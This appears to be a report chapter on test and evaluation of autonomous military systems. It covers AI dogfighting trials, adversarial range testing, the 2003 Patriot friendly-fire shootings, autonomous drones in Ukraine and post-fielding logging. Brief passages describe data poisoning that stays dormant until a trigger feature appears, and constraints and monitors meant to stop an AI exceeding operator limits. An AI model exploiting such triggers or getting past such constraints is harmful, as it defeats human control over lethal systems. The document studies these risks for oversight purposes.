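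Armed forces could collect far more data by planting errors during ordinary training. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If 500 operators each met one unannounced error every three months, they would produce 2,000 observations a year. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person, these would carry about as much information as 1,250 independent observations. If operators missed 10% of the errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 12%, a much more precise estimate than the 40 operators in the earlier example could provide.

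Trainers would also have to count needless aborts, especially if missed errors counted against an operator's record, because operators could then protect themselves by stopping everything. Operators would still know they were in training. But the same operators would use new software and displays as these arrived, so the results would not go out of date as quickly as those of a single experiment. If the share of missed errors rose from 10% to 15% from one quarter to the next, the records would show a statistically significant change about two times in three.

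## Range trials and security testing

Range trials show testers what a simulator left out. In December 2022, AI software from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA flew a real fighter for the first time. The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). A range trial exposes a system to real dust, vibration and radio interference, even if the simulator's programmers did not think to include them.

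Live trials are slow. At four runs a day, the 299 faultless trials that support a claim of 99% success would take 75 days, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. Safety, security, cost and logistics also restrict what testers can try, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). Current weapons need far more airspace than the Pentagon's open-air ranges have. Testers therefore get the most from live runs by using them to check a simulator at selected points and to watch people handle the real equipment.

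### What operational tests have to cover

Contractors and the government both run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational tests, which come before full-rate production. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also describes live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

The difference between developmental and operational tests matters a great deal for evidence about human control. In a developmental flight, a test pilot who knows about the latest software change is ready to take over, while in an operational test, a squadron pilot has a mission to run and may not know about the change.

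The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems adds a looser category, experimentation. Experimenters look for unknowns instead of confirming a specification, and they may change the criteria for success along the way. A successful experiment is a reason to continue development, but it doesn't show that a system is ready for service.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems. One of its strictest requirements is that testers keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. This set must include conditions unlike those in training, so that testers can see how the system copes with distribution shift.

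The manual also requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team. They must test how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They must also test whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Other measures include how quickly the system responds to the user and how often it does something nobody intended. The manual also calls for measurements of operators' thinking and physical responses.

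These are close to the conditions for control set out earlier, but the manual gives no pass marks, so each test organisation has to define for itself when a test is adequate. Two programmes may both report that operators "recognised unexpected behaviour" when one planted a fault in every run and the other asked the operators afterwards.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Excluding reinforcement learning leaves a considerable gap, because researchers use it for air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces software for this kind of training.

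### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, shows how testers can take such software from a simulator to an aircraft. In August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then won all five matches against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Had the two been equally good, the agent would have had only about a 3% chance of doing so. But it faced only one pilot, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent that ignores those rules can take risks that a pilot would not take in a real aircraft.

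The programme skipped its planned next phase, flying the software on a smaller aircraft, and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. This saved a year or more. Before live flights, teams tested the software in simulation and then with real hardware connected.

A joint team conducted 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some agents fought at long range and others practised dogfighting. The aircraft was real but the opponents and weapons were simulated, so a mistake could not cause a collision with an opponent.

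In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The team had also trained and tested the agents on collision avoidance, combat training rules and keeping a clear line of fire.

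ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft to fly the next morning.

This pace helped the developers learn quickly, but it makes the flights hard to use as statistical evidence. Even 21 faultless flights with unchanged software would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 13% per flight. The software changed almost every day, so each version flew only a few times. Each flight included several tests, but they shared the same weather, crew and software version, so they can't be treated as fully independent.

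Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. Programme managers said that who won was not the main question. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear whether he meant flights or simulations. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight. The public evidence therefore supports only the claim that an AI pilot, under careful safeguards, can fly close to another aircraft without an accident.

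### The safety pilots' role

Human pilots were aboard throughout, and none had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Much of the protection came from an older automatic system, a runtime monitor of the kind described earlier. Engineers first showed that it worked in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits, and that when the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

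The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every test flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This was good practice, but it also meant that the AI flew only where a proven system could take over if it failed. An evaluator can't tell from an unused switch how often the automatic trips activated, or whether the pilots would have noticed a subtler mistake.

The safety pilots' performance is also weak evidence of how well a supervisor on the ground would do. A pilot in the cockpit feels the aircraft turn and can act at once. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would close a gap of 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If a remote supervisor's picture took half a second to arrive and their command took another half second to travel back, the gap would shrink by 1,760 feet from those delays alone, without counting the supervisor's reaction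 time.

Kendall argued that people could supervise AI in combat, but that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If he is right about dogfights, human control over an uncrewed fighter will have to come mainly from limits people set beforehand. In that case, a safety pilot's ability to take over shows that the test was safe, but it doesn't show that a commander would have control in war.

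### Measuring whether pilots trust the AI

ACE also examined whether a pilot can manage a wider battle while AI flies the aircraft. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors to record the pilots' physical responses. Highland's *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* describes an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight.

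The researchers recorded how often pilots switched off the autonomy, how often they looked over to check on it, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with ordinary trust questionnaires. Unlike a questionnaire, the measures have the advantage of being collected during the flight, when a pilot's attention may change from one second to the next.

Highland does not assess whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low, and leaves that for later work. A pilot who spends 10% of the time checking the agent might be complacent, or might have judged correctly that it needs little attention. Researchers could tell these apart by planting faults and seeing whether the pilots who check less also miss more of them.

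A later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. With it, pilots did better at their other tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The manoeuvres were live, but the agents' control of the aircraft was simulated. Higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, so a tester would also want to know whether the system helps pilots catch an agent's mistakes.

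### The flights of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train AI agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America describes how engineers randomised the simulated conditions so that the real aircraft would resemble some mixture of the simulations the agents had already experienced. The best of several dozen agents moved up through increasingly accurate simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, about six live flights against simulated missiles. The crew took over when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

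The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Such a move may be safe for the aircraft but still a problem for human control, because a supervisor who doesn't recognise it may mistake it for a malfunction. The move might also make a switch harder to reach.

Everyone Aerospace America interviewed, including a Lockheed Martin manager, had worked on the project. They all agreed that the training method had carried over from simulation to flight, and said the share of missiles evaded was not the point because some were impossible to avoid. That is reasonable for an experiment on training methods, but it leaves open how well the agents would protect an aircraft.

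In April 2026, the X-62A used a real sensor to intercept a real aircraft in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod tracked a crewed T-38 jet and passed its position to the AI, which steered towards it. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, called the work a "landmark step" and reported 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's statement mentioned multiple intercepts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes the figure of 27 to the company. If the 27 intercepts were independent and there were no failed attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence.

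A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to human control. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives the Air Force's account of both programmes. According to *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, engineers installed another supplier's AI agent and evaluated constraints meant to stop an AI from exceeding its operator's limits. A commander would need to know how often the constraints acted and whether the agent ever got past them, but the article reports neither.

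As of May 2025, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, tests on the X-62A had not covered real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air combat. HAVE HEAT has since added a real sensor, but Military & Aerospace Electronics mentions no jamming and no attempt by the T-38 to deceive the sensor. In its follow-on programme, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study several aircraft at once with incomplete information and changing conditions.

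### Surrogates and small steps

The X-62A is a surrogate aircraft that lets testers try autonomy software before they risk the aircraft the software is meant for. The guidebook suggests using a series of surrogates. Software might start in a simple physics model, then move to a small drone such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful flight data. Common interfaces let testers move the software between platforms without rewriting it each time.

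A well-understood surrogate also makes faults easier to trace. If a familiar aircraft drifts off course while running new software, engineers can start by checking the software, whereas with a new drone they would have to suspect the aircraft as well.

The final vehicle may still behave differently from the one used in testing. Suppose engineers test the supply vehicle's software on a lighter vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the loaded supply vehicle brakes at only 3. The software could then pass on the lighter vehicle and fail on the real one, as with the simulator that overestimated the grip of gravel.

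Testers also expand the tested envelope in steps, as the X-62A's crews did when they left nose-to-nose passes until last. Steps of the same size can add different amounts of risk. Going from 10 to 20 km/h adds 2.9 metres to the lighter vehicle's braking distance, but going from 20 to 30 adds 4.8. Testers should therefore take smaller steps as the margin shrinks, and compare each result with the simulator's prediction before continuing. If the vehicle stops a metre later than predicted at 20 km/h, they need to explain the difference before trying 25.

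After a software update, testers have to decide how many of the earlier steps to repeat. If they start again from the first step every time, they may never finish. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the hardest step the system has passed and a few easier ones chosen at random, because an update can also break something the system used to do easily.

### Testing against an enemy

A range can also provide an opponent, which makes security part of the same evidence as safety. A weapon that stays inside its permitted area only while nobody interferes with its navigation has not met a requirement that matters in war. The guidebook recommends repeated adversarial testing, with simulated enemy forces and varied attacks, and an assessment of what each successful attack would do to the mission. Tests of the main kinds of attack might look like this:

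| Attack | What testers vary | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Strength and timing of interference | Whether the system enters its safe state, and how soon |
| False navigation signals | Difference between the reported and the true position | Metres of error before the system raises an alarm |
| Deceptive objects | Mix of decoys, camouflaged targets and harmless objects | Decoys attacked, targets missed and harmless objects attacked |
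| Intrusion into software or links | Access and knowledge given to the attacking team | Functions the team reaches, and whether anyone notices |

The measurements depend on an independent record of what happened. For a navigation test, the range has to track the vehicle by a method that the false signals do not affect. If a weapon keeps a 10-metre margin inside its boundary and its position error grows by half a metre per second, the error uses up the margin in 20 seconds. An alarm after 30 seconds would be too late, even though the system had detected the attack.

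Decoys are less useful for testing once developers have trained the software on them. The Department of Defense manual's rule on withheld data helps, because testers can keep some decoys back, but they should still expect an enemy to build others. If a recognition program rejects nine of ten decoys, the enemy will copy the tenth, and the program's error rate in combat will be much worse than 10%.

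The manual also requires live-fire tests to include data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data used to train or test a model. Range trials are poorly suited to finding it, because a poisoned program could behave normally in every run and fail only when its input contains a feature the attacker chose. Testers therefore also need to inspect the training data and its origins, and the manual requires programme managers to give them access.

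Statistical confidence is generally a poor measure of security against intrusion. If a team of friendly attackers spends two weeks on a system without getting in, the result shows only that a team with those skills and that access failed in that time. It doesn't give the probability that an enemy will fail, because an enemy may have more time or a stolen copy of the software. Once an attacker finds a flaw, exploiting it may work every time.

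Jamming can make failures happen together, which matters most for drone swarms, and tests of single drones cannot show whether it will. Suppose each of 50 drones has a 5% chance of losing its link during a mission. If the losses are independent, an average of 2.5 drones will lose contact, and the swarm may well complete its mission. If one jammer cuts all the links together, the average is the same, but the whole swarm loses contact in 5% of missions.

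Large trials that could reveal problems before equipment reaches troops are rare, according to Schmidt, Guertin and Robert in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. They cite a press report that troops received new equipment and found out too late that an AI guidance system collapsed under jamming and that a drone could not link with a Navy ship. These individual cases don't establish a failure rate, but testers could have looked for both problems before fielding.

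### When the enemy attacks human control

The NATO group behind the tunnel-robot scenario was concerned that an enemy might target human control. Breaking into the software is only one way to do this. In the interceptor example, the operator could handle a second object only if it appeared at least 3.5 seconds after the first. An enemy who sends two cheap decoys one second apart therefore prevents the operator from stopping the second interceptor, even though every component works as designed.

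Cutting the operator off is the simpler case to test. Testers can break the link before authorisation, during an engagement and just after the operator has sent an abort, and check each time that the system follows its lost-link rule. They should also test what happens when the link returns. The system must reject a firing authorisation that expired during the break, but it should still obey a delayed abort.

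A misled operator is harder to detect, because the link works and commands go through. The display might show a friendly marker on a hostile drone, or video that is a minute old. If the operator then holds fire, the system's records will show a person in full control who made a poor decision. Testers need to record what the operator saw and ordered, and compare both with the true situation.

Researchers could measure both problems in one experiment by randomly assigning operators to a normal display, a delayed one, one that fails or one that shows false information. With 40 operators in each group, they could reliably detect a fall to about 65% correct decisions if the rate with the normal display were 90%. They should also measure how long operators take to notice that something is wrong. The manual requires an evaluation of whether users recognise unexpected behaviour, which is a reason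 to run such trials, though it doesn't specify this design.

Operators who have practiced against false displays could start to distrust the screen and abort legitimate engagements, which might be enough for an enemy. Testers therefore need to count needless aborts here too. A good design would give the operator a second source to check, such as an observer on another radio, and the same experiment could show whether operators use it when they have only seconds.

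### The state of US testing capacity

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) does not think its ranges can reproduce a modern electronic battlefield. It calls for more jammers and a wider variety of them, continuously updated surrogates for uncrewed systems, and instruments that record which signals were present during a test. Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. The office also wants a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems and more trained cyber teams to play the attacker. It has an interest in asking for resources, but the gaps it lists are specific enough for others to check.

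Its staff has shrunk at the same time. In May 2025, according to GAO, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its civilian workforce and drop functions that the law does not require or that duplicate others. A second order, in November, called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements so that weapons would reach troops sooner. GAO had sent its draft report to the department months earlier, so it did not assess the second order's effects.

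Schmidt and colleagues argue that the Pentagon has cut independent testing just when frequent software updates demand more of it. Schmidt is not neutral, since he directed the office and approved Manual 5000.101. He and his colleagues report that the leadership responds that a leaner workforce forces innovation, and that the services are trying automated testing so that fewer people can test more.

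The case for automation is plausible in the long run, but Schmidt and colleagues consider the tools too immature to replace experienced testers. Their example is the F-35 fighter's simulator. Its developers abandoned their first design, and the simulator became operational only after industry had built more than 1,000 F-35s. It now provides credible tests that would be too dangerous or expensive on a range. The faults it helped to find were fixable, but fixing them cost more than it would have earlier.

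GAO instead criticises the test system for reacting too late. It found that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely do not call for involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the system or collecting users' views throughout. Involving testers early would help with human control in particular, because a tester who joins before the design is fixed can insist that the system record what its operator saw. Such recording may be difficult to add later. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

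None of these documents measures how the cuts have affected tests of autonomous systems. DOT&E plans to study the remaining workforce for gaps in expertise. It already reports a need for people who can integrate software and analyse data well enough to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

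## Accidents, combat use and monitoring after fielding

In combat, a weapon faces a real enemy, and its operators get no warning that something is about to go wrong. Combat can therefore expose faults that range trials missed, although the conditions are uncontrolled and often unrecorded. In one of the best-documented examples, crews operating the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003, killing three airmen.

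### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

The Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to MIT Technology Review, a computer classifies the objects that the radar tracks and displays them to the crew as icons.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. Late on 22 March, two Tornado jets were returning to a base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, its flight path met a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

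The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing US Central Command, reports less than a minute and says the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks. An article on The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. That interval includes the missile's flight, which probably explains only part of the difference. Although several bodies investigated the shooting, it is hard to establish to the second how long the crew had.

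According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

The inquiry found many contributing factors. The table sorts the main ones and adds a test that might have exposed each.

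| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so a descending jet could meet them | Machine (wrong specification) | Fly friendly jets down real approach routes past the radar |
| The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about | Machine (on the aircraft) | Cut its power and see whether the cockpit shows a warning |
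| The crew fired on a false alarm | Operator, but within the rules | Plant false alarms and record how crews respond |
| Training covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms | Team design | Compare crews with and without false-alarm training |
| The battery lacked its communications equipment and one set of identification codes | Team design | Run an exercise with the same equipment missing |
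| Planners set return routes without allowing for the Patriots' arcs of fire | Organisation | Check the routes against the batteries' positions |

The computer worked as its programmers intended, so checking it against its specification would not have revealed the first problem. The crew followed their rules of engagement. They had the authority to hold fire, and nothing suggests that the system would have fired anyway. But they lacked information, because they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and their training had given them little reason to doubt the icon. Central Command described the crew as newly trained, while the inquiry described them as fully trained. Both descriptions can be accurate if the course left out false alarms.

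The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", but some factors mattered more than others. The inquiry concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification system would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The missing communications equipment made a correct identification less likely, but the inquiry could not conclude that having it would have prevented them.

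### What earlier testing had missed

On 2 April, 11 days after the first shooting, a Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18 returning to the USS Kitty Hawk, killing its US Navy pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

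The Patriot engaged all nine actual missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A tester who looked only at these results would have judged the weapon almost perfect.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The two shootings amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets in the board's summary, or 18%, were friendly. A commander needs both figures. Both are imprecise because they rest on only two events. At 95% confidence, the rate per sortie could be anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

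One of the faults, in the encrypted identification system, was already known, so more testing would not have helped. The system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also reports an Army briefing which said that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missile threats for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

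The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. This makes sense only if all three change together. A crew that had to press a second button but saw the same icon would probably still have fired. The board also accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic mode, so the right amount of operator control depends on what is in the air at the time.

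The board noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the shootings, even though investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. There is much less evidence on drones in Ukraine.

### What the drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Drones in Ukraine use autonomy mainly to navigate, to finish attacks on targets a person chose, and to choose targets themselves.

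The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that this probably makes the drone less dependent on satellite signals, which Ukraine jams. The agency says the drone can also select targets. Ukraine uses the Bumblebee, a drone from companies led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It completes an attack by itself after a person has picked the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

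Uncrewed vehicles are not necessarily autonomous. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked near Kharkiv without sending soldiers forward, reportedly the first offensive operation of its kind, but operators controlled its ground vehicles remotely. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* describes the attack and quotes David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan, who argue that electronic warfare is now so widespread that no commander can count on continuous human control.

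Jamming works best near the target, where an operator most wants control. The strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is (5,000/500)<sup>2</sup>, or 100, times as strong as the operator's. Hills and buildings can weaken the operator's signal further as the drone descends. To counter jamming, an army can lay an optical fibre behind the drone, put a relay in the air, or remove the operator and let the drone finish by itself.

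The best-known case of a drone choosing its own target happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian officers and drone experts said operators had directed the drone to the petrol station. Once there, it chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise, but struck a wall instead.

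The physical evidence supports part of this account. Investigators found no antennas in the wreckage, so nobody could have steered the drone by radio at the end. They also found a small Nvidia computer, which could have processed images on board. The choice of propane tanks is an inference, described as "most likely", by people who belong to or work with one side in the war. The findings are plausible, but no independent body has published a full technical report.

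The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) needs some care. Under the US directive's definitions, the drone was an autonomous weapon if it selected its own target. But people had chosen the petrol station, so they were responsible for sending a weapon to a place where civilians were likely to be.

### Why combat records can mislead

Transformer describes these drones as less accurate than skilled human pilots, but International Business Times reports that developers argue they can be more precise. Neither gives the number of launches and hits.

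Even an honest count would be hard to interpret. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. Video shows 300 hits and 300 misses, and the other 400 disappear after losing their links. The army could report a hit rate of 50% by leaving out the drones that disappeared. The true rate could be from 30%, if none of those 400 hit, to 70%, if they all did. Autonomous drones are especially likely to disappear like this, because armies use them where links fail.

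Comparisons with piloted drones can also go wrong. In this invented example, autonomous drones do slightly worse without jamming and much better with it:

| | Hit rate without jamming | Hit rate under jamming | Share of flights under jamming | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Autonomous drones | 50% | 40% | 90% | 41% |

The autonomous drones look worse in the overall figures, although they are four times as likely to hit under jamming. An analyst can see this only with a record of jamming on each flight.

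Makers and armies also choose what to publish. A maker that wants orders will show hits, and an army may hide a failure so that the enemy doesn't learn how to cause another. Ukraine has more reason to publicise civilian deaths from Russian drones than errors by its own drones. The published cases may still be true, but their number is a poor guide to how often such things happen.

A "hit" also may not be a success. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed if it was aiming at a propane tank, but it may have hit the target it selected if it was aiming at a person or a vehicle. Nobody outside the Russian unit can be sure what the target was, and perhaps nobody inside it can either, since the drone had no link to report its selection. A count of hits would also leave unclear whether the objects struck were lawful targets.

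### Approval without control, and missing records of harm

Records matter even when a person approves every strike. On 16 September 2026, five witnesses testified at a hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the US House of Representatives. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One of them, the ethicist Joe Chapa, addressed auditing decisions afterwards. The warning was expert opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the scenario of the lookout who confirmed a threat score of 61% with three seconds to spare. A record containing only "approved" would not distinguish that lookout from an officer who had studied the target for an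 hour.

A disputed strike in Iran shows how hard it is to establish AI's role without better records. On 28 February, a US missile struck a girls' school in southern Iran and killed more than 170 people, according to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*. Mehr is Iranian and has an interest in the story. It quotes an American senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for a fact. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations. None of this establishes that AI contributed to the strike on the school. A log of where the target came from, how old the data were and who checked them could settle whether it did.

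The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included a shared data platform with standard incident reports, which would have helped with part of this. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Army had completed three of five trial versions and was on track to put the platform into first use that October. Also in February, two senior officials proposed cutting the programme. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the platform and never delivered it. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had lost many of its staff. Three of the centre's nine purposes set by law depended on the platform.

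The department disputes some of this. The Joint Staff wanted the report to say that the department's components still met their legal duties, but the inspector general found no new evidence in its reply. The Under Secretary for Policy rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. Critics think the report is too mild, and a former head of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). The programme also had problems before 2025, including slow hiring and a tracking tool with incomplete and inaccurate data. Just Security notes that many of the findings match earlier research by the advocacy group CIVIC on the previous administration.

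The Intercept writes that on the day the report came out, the US commander of the war in Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The missing database platform may be part of the reason, but corroboration also requires people to collect reports from outside the armed forces, compare them with strike records and examine the site or images of it. The cuts affected those people as well as the software.

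### What to record

Monitoring after fielding is part of testing. The Department of Defense guidebook covers testing during operations and sustainment as well as before acceptance. The auditors found that officials on three of ten AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding, which suggests that practice does not yet match the guidance.

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct who knew and decided what, and when. For the Patriot, it would include:

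- the radar track, the classification and the criteria that produced it
- the software version and the identification codes on board
- the exact screen that the crew saw, including the other tracks
- each query, reply, order and button press, with its time
- the state of every communications link

The times have to come from synchronised clocks. If the display's clock ran 20 seconds ahead of the launcher's, a crew who fired 60 seconds after the warning would appear to have fired after 40.

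An attack drone may destroy its own log when it explodes. Before launch, the operators should therefore record the permitted area, the kinds of target, the time limit and the software version, along with the name of the person who approved these settings. In the Zaporizhzhia case, such a record would show whether someone had told the drone to look for propane tanks. A copy should go to an office outside the unit, because a unit under investigation could otherwise alter the only copy.

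Near misses are worth recording too. Suppose a system wrongly labels 40 friendly aircraft as hostile in a year, and crews stop 38 of the engagements. If the army records only the two shootings, it can't tell whether the machine makes few errors and crews miss most of them, or it makes many and crews catch most of them. With all 40 on record, the army can see that the machine raises more than three false alarms a month and estimate that crews miss 5% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17%. Crews will report near misses honestly only if doing so doesn't damage their careers, so automatic recording is more reliable.

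### Noticing change and testing again

Some changes are visible before anyone fires. In 2003, planners knew how many friendly aircraft would fly each day and could have compared that traffic with the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's automatic procedures suited. Software can check for less obvious changes. Suppose the base-defence system referred 5% of vehicles to a lookout in testing. In a week when 400 vehicles pass, it should refer about 20. If it refers 36, chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the tested rate it would refer 36 or more in fewer than one such week in a thousand.

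Such an alarm may have a cause other than system error, such as a real increase in attackers or a new market down the road. Reviewers have to find out what a random sample of the vehicles actually were, including some that the system let through, because there is otherwise no record of vehicles it let through by mistake. An enemy can also change tactics while keeping the overall numbers normal.

After a software update, testers can run the new version on recorded data, or let it run silently beside the old one in service. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 recorded tracks, analysts need to examine only those 60 to see whether the update reduced or increased errors. Across all 10,000 tracks, the error rate can't have changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so testers also need new cases that neither version has seen.

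The operators need retesting as well. If an update changes when the system switches to automatic mode, a crew who knew the old version well may predict its behaviour less accurately than a new crew. Testers could give both crews the same planted errors before the update goes to other units.

### When to withdraw a system

The 11 days between the Patriot shootings were far too short for an inquiry. The Defense Science Board's task force didn't start work until August and finished in June 2004. Commanders therefore need rules, set in advance, for restricting a weapon before anyone knows why it failed.

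A stricter trigger for suspending automatic mode catches a worsening system sooner but also suspends acceptable systems more often. Suppose a commander accepts one serious misidentification in 1,000 engagements, and the units together carry out 200 engagements a month. If a single misidentification triggers suspension, a system that just meets the standard still has an 18% chance of being suspended each month. Requiring two in the same month reduces that chance to under 2%. But a system that has become ten times worse would then have about a 41% chance of avoiding suspension each month, and more people may die while it stays in use.

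A single event could instead trigger a partial restriction. After the Tornado's loss, for example, commanders could have ordered batteries to hold fire on suspected anti-radiation missiles unless a second radar confirmed them. That would have put the crews in more danger from real anti-radiation missiles, so the commanders would have had to judge how many Iraq was likely to fire. The order might not have saved the F/A-18, which the computer misclassified as a ballistic missile.

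Someone outside the unit that depends on the weapon should have the authority to restrict it, and that person needs the logs promptly. The weapon should also be restricted if the unit stops supplying logs. Otherwise, a failing system could stay in service because nobody was counting its errors.

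## Combining the evidence into a decision to field a system

Officials who decide whether to field a weapon may receive trial results, proofs, simulations and operator experiments, each about a different part of the weapon or its crew. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* divides an assurance case into three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument is the reasoning for why results from test conditions should also hold in service.

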